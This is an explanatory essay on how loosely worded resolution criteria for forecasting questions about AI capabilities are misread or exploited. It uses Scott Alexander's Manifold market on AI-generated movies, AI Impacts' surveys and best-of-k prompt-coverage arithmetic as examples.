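# Resolution criteria for forecasting questions about AI capabilities: how loose wording is misread or exploited, and how to tighten it

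## Forecasting questions and how they are resolved

A forecasting question is about a future event. People answer it with a probability, and someone later settles it by checking what happened. Forecasting websites, betting exchanges and research teams use these questions to collect many people's judgement on elections, economic figures, wars and the progress of AI. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rule that determines which events settle it as YES, NO or void. The resolver is the person, panel, institution or program that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. If two forecasters read the same criteria differently, they are forecasting different events, even if both answer 70%.

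### From draft to payout

A question on Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, has a title, background and resolution criteria. One such title was "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The background for that question might cover how unemployment had changed since the start of the pandemic and what economists expected next. The background only informs forecasters. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows them when they conflict with the background.

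The resolution criteria for a question about unemployment must be more specific than its title. The US government publishes several unemployment rates, with and without seasonal adjustment, and revises old figures. A careful writer names the agency and the series, states whether the first published figure or a revised one counts, and specifies how the question resolves if the rate exactly equals the threshold, such as 5.0%. These details often go in the fine print, a separate block of text where the writer can also explain what happens if the agency publishes no figure for a month.

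Once a moderator approves the draft, the question opens. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changing the wording after that, because people have already made forecasts based on it. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the close date. The resolution date, when the writer expects the answer to be known, comes later and is often only a guess. Exchanges also separate closing from resolution. The *Market FAQs* of Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, explain that trading may stop before or after the event, and that traders must wait for the official figure even if they think the answer is already obvious.

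The unemployment rate fell below 5% before the deadline, and Metaculus resolved the question as No.

After a question resolves, the forecasts are scored. One of the scores Metaculus currently uses is the Baseline score, on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and full confidence in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster at 80% for Yes receives +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. The larger penalty discourages forecasters from exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes the probability is 80% and enters 80% can expect 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points. If she enters 90% instead, her possible scores are +85 and −232, and her expected score drops to 21. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper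 when, as here, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes.

Metaculus also averages the score over the question's whole planned life, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Suppose the unemployment question was planned to run for 100 days but resolved No after 60. A forecaster who gave Yes an 80% chance throughout would get −132 × 0.6, or about −79. Without the zeros, a forecaster could game the score by leaning towards No early on and towards Yes later, whatever she believed, because the question could resolve No in any month but Yes only at the very end.

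### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market has no need of a scoring formula, because traders pay each other. They buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the question resolves YES, and nothing if it resolves NO. In the example that Manifold, a prediction-market site, gives to newcomers, a YES share costs 50 cents and the true chance of the event is 60%. A buyer then makes 10 cents a share on average. In general, someone who believes in a probability p and buys at a price q gains 1 − q with probability p and loses q with probability 1 − p, which gives an expected profit of

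p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy YES shares, which pushes the price up, while anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to buy NO shares, which pushes it down. The price settles where these pressures balance, and people read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance.

People disagree about how far to trust that reading. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten defends it by arguing that if a market did consistently worse than the best expert, a trader could get rich by betting on the expert's opinion every time. This seems right for a busy market on next month's election, but the argument is weaker where few people trade, or where a trader must lock up her money for years to correct a small error. There is also some evidence that forecasters can beat markets. The psychologist Philip Tetlock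 ran the Good Judgment Project, a large team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) reported that teams of the project's best forecasters outperformed its own prediction market by about 25 or 30 percent. Economists could reply that this market did not use real money, and Tetlock conceded that he had not shown that his forecasters could reliably beat large, liquid markets.

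For questions about AI, a more important caveat is that the price tracks the probability that the resolver will declare YES, which may differ from the probability that the event happens. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that a system will be able to do some task. She thinks there is only a two-in-three chance that the resolver will accept the evidence if it can, and no chance of a YES if it can't. She should pay at most 60 cents. Someone who reads the resulting price as a forecast about the technology will think traders are more doubtful about it than they are.

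### Who writes the question and who settles it

On Manifold, anyone can create a market, and the creator usually resolves it. Traders bet with mana, a play currency that they cannot convert into cash. Creators may use their own judgement, which Manifold defends because it allows less objective questions, such as whether the creator will enjoy a new product. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. Traders are therefore betting partly on how the creator will interpret the question, and they can learn the creator's habits from earlier markets.

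Polymarket is a real-money prediction market that runs on a blockchain. It attaches rules to every market and warns traders that these rules, not the title, determine the outcome. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting a bond of the same size. According to Polymarket, a second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a crypto token, who still have to interpret the market's wording. Polymarket says a disputed resolution takes four to six days in total.

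Kalshi, where traders also stake real money, writes and resolves its own questions. Users may suggest a market, but the exchange writes the terms and files them with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as it did for a contract on the question "Will student debt be forgiven?" (Kalshi, 2022). Each contract's terms name a source agency, whose data determine the outcome, and the exchange's staff apply the terms to those data. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the time this takes depends mostly on when the agency provides its data.

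Metaculus has no trading. Any logged-in user can propose a question, moderators select and edit the proposals, and usually only the site's administrators resolve them. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority over that question. Nobody loses money over a bad resolution, but a forecaster who reads a vague question reasonably may still get a poor score. Administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous if they cannot establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. In both cases, forecasts on the question are not scored.

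Two people can bet privately, without a platform, and write the terms themselves. Their stakes imply a probability, since someone who puts up $70 against $30 on an event breaks even on average if its chance is 70%. Afterwards, the bettors agree on who won or ask a third person to decide. A single loose sentence can be enough for friends who share an understanding of what they meant, but strangers on a market have only the text to rely on.

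### Operationalisation and the clairvoyance test

Most questions people have about the future are too vague for a resolver to settle. Operationalisation replaces a broad idea with something that can be checked. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries to a forecasting contest, gives an example. "Will Congress do a good job?" is too vague to resolve. Asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 is much better, but polling firms disagree with one another and may publish nothing that day. The third version uses the first update of the *New York Times* approval tracker to appear after that date, which leaves almost no room for dispute. However, the question is now about popularity rather than performance, and a legislature can do a good job and still be unpopular.

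Tetlock's clairvoyance test checks whether a question has been operationalised far enough. The writer imagines giving the question to a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but cannot ask what the writer meant, and considers whether she could say definitively if the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?", an example from Metaculus, fails the test because she could see every trade balance and naval deployment until 2050 and still not know which of them counted as decline. Asking whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies by GDP before 2050 comes closer, because she would only need to look at the rankings, but it doesn't specify which measure of GDP to use. The question passes once "at market exchange rates" is added, since the IMF also publishes GDP adjusted for differences in price levels, and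 China is already ahead on those figures.

A question can pass the test and still not be worth asking. Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: policymakers care about the stability of the eurozone, but a question that a resolver can settle, such as one about Spanish bond yields, gives them rather little information about it. His main remedy is to ask a cluster of narrow questions, each slightly relevant to the big one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, one might ask about clashes around particular islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. He also mentions a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT, who worked with the project, to ask whether a panel of experts will judge at the end of a year that a country has become more aggressive. Nobody has to define "aggressive", because the panel's verdict is itself an event that a clairvoyant could see.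 But the word is still vague, and forecasters now have to predict how the experts will use it.

### Why AI capabilities are harder to word

Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that fails the clairvoyance test. It is unclear what would count as an AI's goal, or how to tell one goal from another. Questions about what AI systems can do are usually less vague, but they lack several things that writers of other questions take for granted.

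No official body certifies that an AI system can now write a novel. The company that built the system may announce that it can, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Independent researchers may test the system, but they choose tasks for their own purposes, and those tasks may not match the wording of the question. Election questions are easier to resolve because officials declare the result. One Kalshi election contract lists its source agencies in order of authority, beginning with the state's Secretary of State or chief election officer. Questions about asset prices are easier still. For its markets on whether a price will go up or down, Polymarket compares two averages from the same data feed by a fixed rule, so the same observations always give the same result and no one has to vote.

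Capabilities also come in degrees, but they lack an accepted unit like the unemployment rate, where a threshold of 5% means much the same to everyone who reads it. A system that writes fiction may manage a page before it manages a chapter, and may do well in one genre but fail in another. The question writer has to choose a threshold somewhere in that range. Without a common scale, two people can agree on every detail of what the system produced and still disagree about whether it "can write fiction".

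A data source can change between a question's opening and its resolution. Metaculus notes that question writers often assume, without saying so, that the source will keep the same method. If a source becomes defunct or obsolete, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent. This works for labour statistics, which change slowly and have close substitutes, but AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare systems, are less stable. Their maintainers may correct faulty tasks, add harder ones, or retire the whole set once the best systems score close to the maximum. Developers may also train their systems on the published tasks, which would make a score of 90% at the deadline weaker evidence of ability than the same score when the question opened. Describing the ability in ordinary words instead avoids this problem, but resolution then depends on someone's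 judgement again.

Many first drafts take that second course. A typical question about an image generator or a chatbot resolves YES if the system gives "good output for most prompts", where a prompt is the instruction a user types in. The clairvoyant would need definitions of "good", "most" and "prompts", although most readers would feel that they know what the phrase means.

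## Listing what a capability claim leaves open

A question writer can find the gaps in a phrase like "good output for most prompts" by asking, word by word, what two reasonable people could disagree about. Traders with a stake in the answer will usually find more gaps than the writer did. In one market about AI, thousands of people have traded on three short sentences and have argued for years about what those sentences mean.

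### The 2028 movie market

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, created the Manifold question *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*. The AI has to make the movie "to a prompt", and his example is a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The result should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". It doesn't have to pass a full Turing test, which presumably means viewers may be able to tell that an AI made it, but it does have to be "pretty good". The public doesn't need access to the AI, as long as someone has confirmed that it exists.

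In late 2024 and early 2025, the price on Manifold was about 40%, with about 3,100 traders. By April 2026 it had fallen to 26%, with 4,400 traders. Some of that fall may date from March 2026, when OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, its video generator, and at least one trader bet the price down on the news. By June 10, 2026, the price had risen to 32%, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Alexander's markets. The criteria did not change during this time.

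### What the three sentences leave open

Quality is the most obvious gap. In May 2025, one trader on Manifold took "pretty good" to mean that the film must stay watchable and coherent, so some morphing in the background would not matter. Another thought Alexander was only excusing telltale signs of AI, such as a fondness for one type of camera shot, and that the film still had to seem like a real movie. A film that viewers can follow but would never pay to see satisfies only the first reading. Comparing it with studio films doesn't settle the question, since studios make mistakes too. One trader cited the television series *Fringe*, in which a dead character turned up alive because of an episode left over from an earlier season.

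"Comparable" also leaves open which qualities are being compared. A trading bot that bet on NO listed plot, character development, direction and acting as separate obstacles. A film could match a studio film's visuals but have a script that makes no sense, and the criteria don't determine whether strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another.

The title also leaves unclear whether the AI must be able to make one film or any film. A single success would satisfy "a full high-quality movie to a prompt", but a trader who claimed to be a major holder of NO shares took the phrase to mean an arbitrary movie in an arbitrary style. Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able to accurately follow* let traders add prompts and bet on each one separately, because its creator thought that an AI might succeed with some and fail with others. A question writer could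 also set a standard between one film and any film, with a minimum share of prompts that must succeed and a limit on the number of attempts at each.

The prompt could be almost any length. Alexander's example has about ten words, but one trader asked whether anything that fits into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, would count as a prompt. Others replied that a full script would not count, because the AI should have to write its own. The example supports their reading, but the wording alone does not. Manifold's *Another way of putting it*, a market on the first feature film made completely by AI, limits the prompt to 2,048 characters. A human could still supply the premise, the main characters and the ending in a synopsis of that length, which is a few hundred words.

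Other forecasters have divided the work differently. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, borrows Alexander's wording but asks only for a movie script, so the AI doesn't have to make video. A Metaculus question on AI movies requires only that an AI create all the audiovisual material, so humans could supply the script and edit the result, as one reader of both questions pointed out. A system could succeed on any one of the three questions years before it succeeds on another, even though people might describe them all as forecasts about "AI movies".

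The claim also leaves open whether "an AI" means a single model or a pipeline, in which software passes work from one model to another. Current video models make short clips. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gives their length as about 8 seconds for Google's Veo 3.1 and at most 20 for OpenAI's Sora 2. A two-hour film lasts 7,200 seconds, so a model that had to produce it in one piece would need to generate 360 times Sora 2's maximum length. A pipeline could instead join 900 clips of 8 seconds each, but it would have to plan the clips and keep the characters, voices and story consistent across them, which is hard in a different way.

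Most traders who discussed pipelines seemed willing to accept them. One asked in 2026 what would happen if Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scripted and edited the whole movie. Another answered that the system could contain any number of models, custom prompts and hand-built connections, as long as each movie took one person about 20 seconds of prompting. This test is useful because it allows any amount of human work on the system but almost none on the individual film. Alexander once sketched a crude pipeline in which GPT-4 wrote a summary and expanded it into an outline, and Sora then generated the film a minute at a time. That suggests he would accept a pipeline, though the sketch is not a ruling.

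The choice affects the forecast considerably. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, Tianwei Yin, a research scientist at the image-editing start-up Reve, expected AI systems to reach five minutes of video by the following year and an hour not long after. He expected the hour to come from combining different existing technologies. A forecaster who agrees with him should be much less optimistic about the market if they read it as requiring a single model.

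If a pipeline is allowed, someone or something has to choose which clips to keep. One trader on Manifold imagined a video model that produced one movie-worthy clip in 50, with another AI throwing out the rest. Another trader found it implausible that a model would occasionally be good enough for Hollywood but fail most of the time. At one usable clip in 50, a film of 900 clips would take about 45,000 attempts, or 100 hours of footage. That would not be prohibitively expensive. At ten cents a second, the price of Google's Gemini Omni Flash in July 2026, it would cost $36,000. The criteria are harder to apply if a human chooses the clips, since the finished film might look exactly the same.

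*Another way of putting it* excludes films in which a human stitches shots together or picks the best next one, but it allows humans to choose among finished films by showing several to focus groups before releasing one. Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success?* requires AI to create at least 99% of the script, dialogue and core creative content. This threshold is imprecise because nobody has a unit for narrative choices. A human who changes only the ending, for example, may have altered 1% of the words but most of the story.

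Alexander's criteria set no limit on cost, so a laboratory could spend months of computing time on one film and still satisfy them, as one trader argued. The creator of the market on 2030 prompts instead requires the AI to be publicly accessible and to cost less than about $100 per movie. This limits the question to products people can use, whereas Alexander's also covers a secret prototype that only its developer can afford to run.

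Someone would have to confirm that a secret prototype exists, but "confirmed to exist" doesn't specify who. FutureSearch's version of the question accepts a credible demonstration, a research publication or an announcement by a major AI lab or studio. These differ greatly in strength, and a company's own announcement is the weakest. Even a finished film is poor evidence of how it was made. One trader linked to an impressive video while doubting that it was made entirely by AI. A stronger test would have an outsider choose the prompt and watch the system run, which would also give some evidence on whether it can make more than one film.

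FutureSearch's version also adds a minimum length of 90 minutes and a deadline of January 1, 2028. FutureSearch calls success by then "very unlikely", partly because it expects an AI to struggle with "zero-defect continuity". Alexander's market doesn't set such a strict standard, so a reader who applied this forecast to it without adjusting for the difference would bet too heavily on NO.

Even the date can be disputed. On Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*, another of Alexander's markets, a trader objected that if an AI were developed in December 2028, the title would be true but the market would still resolve NO because it closes too early. The movie market avoids that problem by having "early 2028" in its title. However, "be able to" in early 2028 is slightly different from "have done so by" early 2028. If a company demonstrated a suitable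 system in 2027 and then dismantled it, Alexander would have to decide whether an AI was still able to make the movie.

### A bad film as the yardstick

Naming an example can help reduce the dispute about quality. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* has the same terms as Alexander's market, except that the AI need only match the worst filmmakers. The standard is *The Room*, Tommy Wiseau's famously bad drama, or another well-known bad movie such as *Birdemic*. The film must have a minimally coherent plot and cinematography, its characters must usually say and do things that advance the plot, and watching all of it must not be too painful.

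A comparison with *The Room* is easier to apply than "pretty good", because anyone can watch the film. It still requires judgement, because an AI film is likely to be bad in different ways. *The Room* has terrible dialogue, but its actors' faces stay the same from shot to shot. Somebody must decide how much strange movement in an AI film is as bad as the dialogue in *The Room*.

In September 2024 this market was at 68%, with 205 traders, while Alexander's was at about 40%. Any AI that meets his standard should also meet the lower one, so if traders read the two markets consistently, the 28-point difference is the probability that AI will reach the level of *The Room* but not that of a studio film. This is a rough estimate, because the market for bad films had far fewer traders, and one of them complained that savvy people avoided such markets after Manifold stopped lending traders money against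 their long-term positions.

Naming a bad film did not settle the other variables, and the traders argued about those too. One said AI could already do the job and described eight steps, from writing a script with Claude to adding music with a separate program. The process would take a couple of weeks and several hundred dollars, but the question only requires an AI that is "able to" do it and sets no limit on time or cost. Another trader replied that doing the steps separately would not count. They agreed about what the software could do in 2024 but not about whether a person who moves files between programs is part of the AI.

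### The House on the Borderland

In July 2026, for example, a hobbyist with a YouTube channel used AI to make a feature-length adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Claude Fable 5 wrote the storyboard and the code, and coordinated the other models. Google's Veo and Gemini Omni Flash generated the video. Other systems supplied keyframes, narration and music or reviewed the results. In total, the project used twelve models from five companies.

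The film runs for 6,454 seconds, or about 108 minutes. It uses 849 of the 6,358 clips that the models generated, or about 13%. At Omni Flash's price, the footage in the final cut would have cost $645.40, and all the generated footage would have cost $5,146.10. The maker called the result a failure, even with human assistance.

The maker gave the models substantial help. Claude's first storyboard was only 49 minutes long, and the maker had to have it rewritten. After watching a cut, the maker typically wrote about 400 lines of complaints. The models tended to fix the large classes of problems and leave the rest unfixed. Faces and left-right directions were constant problems, and Veo often gave dialogue to the wrong character. One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but often could not tell why anything was happening. Another noticed characters admiring a waterfall while facing away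 from it.

The table applies a lenient and a strict reading of each variable to this film.

| Variable | Lenient reading | Strict reading | The film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Viewers can follow it and sit through it | It could pass for a studio release | Fails the strict reading; doubtful on the lenient one |
| Range | One successful film | Any film a user requests | One film, which its maker considers a failure |
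| Length | At least 90 minutes | At least 120 minutes | Meets only the lenient reading |
| Prompt | Any text the model can take in | A sentence or two | Fails both, because the maker gave instructions over many rounds |
| System | Several models joined by software | One model | Meets only the lenient reading |
| Human role | People may review and request changes | Nobody intervenes after the prompt | Meets only the lenient reading |
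| Cost | No limit | Under about $100 | Meets only the lenient reading |
| Proof | The film is public | An outsider watches the system make it | Meets only the lenient reading |

The film meets the lenient reading of most variables, but Alexander could easily resolve NO if this were the best example available. A film has to satisfy every criterion, and this one fails the prompt requirement whatever he thinks of its quality. It may be as watchable as *The Room*, but the market on low-quality films also requires a film made to a prompt, and 400 lines of notes after each viewing are hard to describe as one. Since the film adapts a published novel, a stricter writer might also ask how much of the story the AI invented.

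A single change would make the case difficult. Suppose in late 2027 a model can watch each cut, write the 400 lines of notes and keep working until it has dealt with all of them. A person then types one sentence and receives a film that is noticeably better than this one but noticeably worse than a studio's. The pipeline and the discarded clips would no longer matter much, and the market's resolution would depend on what counts as "pretty good". This is plausible, because the maker expects the problems to be fixed by the end of 2027, a few weeks before Alexander has to decide.

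Other films raise the same doubt about human work. FutureSearch mentions the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, whose makers made thousands of generations by hand and edited heavily. If someone cites a film like these as evidence that the market should be higher, the first question is how many hours people spent on it.

### What an unsettled reading does to a price

Suppose a trader thinks that an AI has a 5% chance of meeting a strict reading of the criteria by the deadline and a 60% chance of meeting a lenient one. She has no idea which reading the resolver will adopt, so she gives them even odds. The fair price for her is

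0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%.

This figure is not her probability for either event. By her own estimates, 32.5% is 27.5 points too high as a forecast of studio-quality films and 27.5 points too low as a forecast of watchable films.

In general, if *w* is the chance that the resolver adopts the lenient reading, and *L* and *S* are the probabilities of success on the lenient and strict readings, the fair price is

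P = wL + (1 − w)S.

The price on June 10, 2026 was 32%, very close to the example. But it would also be 32% if everyone were sure of the reading and gave the film a 32% chance, or if *L* were 90%, *S* were 10% and *w* were 27.5%. These cases involve very different expectations about AI, but a reader can't tell them apart from the price alone.

Changes in price are just as hard to interpret. With *L* at 60% and *S* at 5%, a fall in *w* from about 64% to 38% would take the price from 40% to 26%, matching the market's fall between early 2025 and April 2026. This could happen without any news about video models, for example if traders came to believe that Alexander was a harsh film critic. The actual fall probably had several causes, including the closure of Sora, but the price history alone can't show how much each contributed.

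Uncertainty about the reading can also make the price respond less to real news. If a new model raises *L* by 10 points and leaves *S* unchanged, and traders are evenly split between the readings, the price should rise by only 5 points. When Google released Veo 3, which generates video with sound, in May 2025, traders noticed that the market had hardly moved. One took this as a sign that the earlier price had been well calibrated, and another replied that the evidence did not support so definite a conclusion. The second trader seems right, because the price would have hardly moved whether traders had already anticipated Veo 3 or cared mostly about the meaning of "high-quality".

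Two traders can bet against each other even when they agree entirely about the technology. Suppose both accept the 5% and the 60%, but one assumes the lenient reading and the other the strict one. If a winning share pays 100 mana and the price is 30%, the first expects to gain 30 mana on each YES share, and the second expects to gain 25 mana on each NO share. When the market resolves, one of them will look like the better forecaster of AI only because she guessed correctly what Alexander meant.

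One trader on Manifold did this openly. He had bought YES on Pfau's question, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, believing that a plausible explanation of an idea would be enough. Pfau then added details about how original the AI's philosophy had to be. After reading them, the trader sold his shares and bought NO because he had not seen a language model produce novel thought. His opinion of the models had not changed, but anyone watching only the price would have seen a bet against AI.

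### Betting on the resolver

In May 2025, a trader on Alexander's market linked to one of several side markets on how Alexander would resolve it. Such a market can in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If its traders think there is a 30% chance that he would accept a coherent film with obvious visual faults, that 30% is an estimate of *w*. With *L* at 60% and *S* at 5%, the main market should be at 21.5%. A much higher price would suggest that traders are more optimistic about the technology than these figures imply.

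This takes more than two market prices. The formula contains four quantities, three of them unknowns on the right-hand side, and the prices of the main market and one side market determine only two of the four. Another market on a clearly defined lower standard would help, such as the one that uses *The Room* as its benchmark, but its creator's idea of a watchable film may not match the lenient reading of Alexander's terms. A market on how Alexander would judge a borderline film also can't pay out properly unless such a film exists. If the best film of early 2028 is plainly terrible or plainly excellent, his verdict won't show where he would have drawn the line, and the side market's creator will have to cancel the bets or settle them on some other basis.

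Traders look for clues about how Alexander will judge the question. One with a NO position worried that he might accept a film in which the characters' legs blend together, and another replied flatly that he would not. A third recalled that Alexander gave the event about a 2% chance when he made the prediction. If that is right, it is decent evidence for a strict reading, because someone who gives an event a 2% chance probably has a demanding event in mind. It would also put a newcomer who has read only the criteria at a disadvantage against someone who knows the blog. On the computer-games market, a trader who had bet heavily on several of Alexander's questions said it was much more fun to bet on the event than on "nuances of a creator's intention".

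Asking Alexander about prompt length would be simpler than running a side market on it. One sentence from him would settle what traders can otherwise only estimate, and one trader suggested that he provide it. But a late clarification costs money for people who reasonably read the original wording differently, so the best time to find the gaps is before anyone has traded.

### How much wording moves expert forecasts

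Traders on a betting site have a reason to argue for whichever reading pays them more, which might explain these disputes. Surveys of AI researchers offer a way to check, because the respondents have no shares to defend. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about when human-level AI will arrive, using two descriptions of it.

AI Impacts says "high-level machine intelligence" exists when AI can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the researchers' date for occupations should be no later than their date for tasks.

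Their answers go strongly the other way. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to perform every task by 2047. The corresponding year for every occupation was 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports these results and calls the gap of about 70 years surprising, but the first survey had already found one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that survey and put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, far later than the date for all tasks. When AI Impacts introduced the 2023 results, it remarked that the two questions had, "as always", produced very different answers.

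The fourth edition appeared in September 2026 and is based on answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

| Survey conducted in | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
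| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between the first survey and the latest, AI went from playing board games to writing working software, and the forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved 19 years earlier. Within the latest survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the date 56 years later.

According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. The order of the questions could also be part of it. In 2023, researchers who received the occupations question were first asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of responsibilities that wouldn't occur to her when reading "every task". AI Impacts asked some participants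 the tasks question and others the occupations question, so the averages show that two groups drawn from the same population can give answers decades apart to questions that seem almost equivalent, but not that individual researchers contradicted themselves.

AI Impacts also asks the question in two ways. Some people give the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others give the chance that it will be reached by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

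The size of the survey gap can't be applied to the movie market, where traders can study the criteria for weeks and question one another in the comments. But the survey results are easier to interpret, because AI Impacts asked its two questions separately and a reader can see which one produced 2042 and which produced 2098. In the market, traders who read Alexander's criteria strictly and those who read them leniently all contribute to the same price, so a reader can't separate their forecasts.

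## Deciding how many prompts must succeed

Alexander's movie market doesn't specify whether an AI has to make one film or any film requested. Requiring "good output for most prompts" is more specific because it sets a threshold for prompt coverage, the share of a stated set of prompts for which a system gives an acceptable output. But two people who agree that coverage must exceed 50% can still disagree about how many attempts each prompt gets and which prompts belong in the set, and either choice can reverse the answer.

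### From one prompt to any prompt

The weakest criterion requires only that some prompt succeeds. Anyone who wants a YES can then try thousands of prompts and publish the one good result. A question writer can prevent this by naming a prompt in advance, such as Alexander's crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. Stricter criteria require success on more than half of a set of prompts, on nearly all of them, or on any prompt a person might type.

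The table shows how likely three systems are to meet each demand in a test of 20 random prompts, with one attempt per prompt. The systems' true coverage is 45%, 80% and 97%.

| Demand | 45% system | 80% system | 97% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One prompt named in advance | 45% | 80% | 97% |
| More than half (11 or more) | 25% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
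| Nearly all (18 or more) | under 0.01% | 21% | 98% |
| All 20 | under 0.01% | 1% | 54% |

Requiring a named prompt to succeed has no fixed place in this order. It is easier than requiring "more than half" for the 45% system but harder for the 80% system, because one unlucky choice of prompt is enough for a NO. The prompt may also fail for a reason that has little to do with ability. For example, one trader on Manifold thought a copyright filter might well block the crossover.

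"Any prompt" is even stricter than the last row suggests, because people can test more than 20 prompts. If a system succeeds on 99.9% of prompts, someone who tries 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and someone who tries 5,000 will almost certainly find one. A sceptic would need far fewer, because she would pick prompts she expects to fail. She could even request something impossible, such as a silent film with a memorable theme song.

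### The two quantities in "most prompts"

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given prompt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the system fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Some prompts are easier than others, so p varies, and coverage is an average over the prompt population, meaning all the prompts a tester might draw, weighted by how often each comes up:

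coverage = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Under this best-of-k rule, a prompt passes if at least one of k attempts is acceptable. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the average of p.

Suppose an erratic system has a 50% chance of success on every prompt, while a specialised system always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both have coverage of 50%. With ten attempts, the erratic system fails all ten on only about one prompt in 1,024, so its coverage rises to 99.9%, while the specialised system's stays at 50%. The phrase "most prompts" doesn't distinguish between how many prompts a system can handle and how often it handles them.

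Real systems fall somewhere between these two. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, its coverage would be 50% with one attempt and about 67% with ten, much closer to the specialised system than to the erratic one. But six failures don't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail six times in a row 74% of the time, so a hundred attempts might produce a success where six did not.

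*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, for the same average success, a wider spread between easy and hard problems lowers best-of-k coverage. A system with the better average can therefore fall behind when both systems get more attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. The first system has success chances of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, an average of 53%. The second has chances of 5%, 10% and 25%, an average of 13%. They are almost level at ten attempts, and at 20 the second system leads by 84% to 67%, because it often solves the problem on which the first almost always fails.

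The same thing happens with current models. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, gave each model eight attempts at every task. These are the results from one of its test settings.

| Model | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20 (80%) | 8 (32%) |
| Grok | 20 (80%) | 1 (4%) |
| Gemini | 19 (76%) | 0 (0%) |
| Opus | 17 (68%) | 6 (24%) |

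If a question asked whether each model could do most of these tasks, a best-of-eight rule would give YES for all four models, and a rule requiring eight successes out of eight would give NO for all four. The ranking also changes, with Opus last under the lenient rule and second under the strict one.

Companies sometimes report results under the strict kind of rule. AA-AnalystAgent is a test in which models answer questions from spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that its GPT-6.2 Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The success rate for a single attempt could still be higher. It would be 62.5% if Astra always got the same questions right and the others wrong, but 91% if it had an equal chance on every question, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625.

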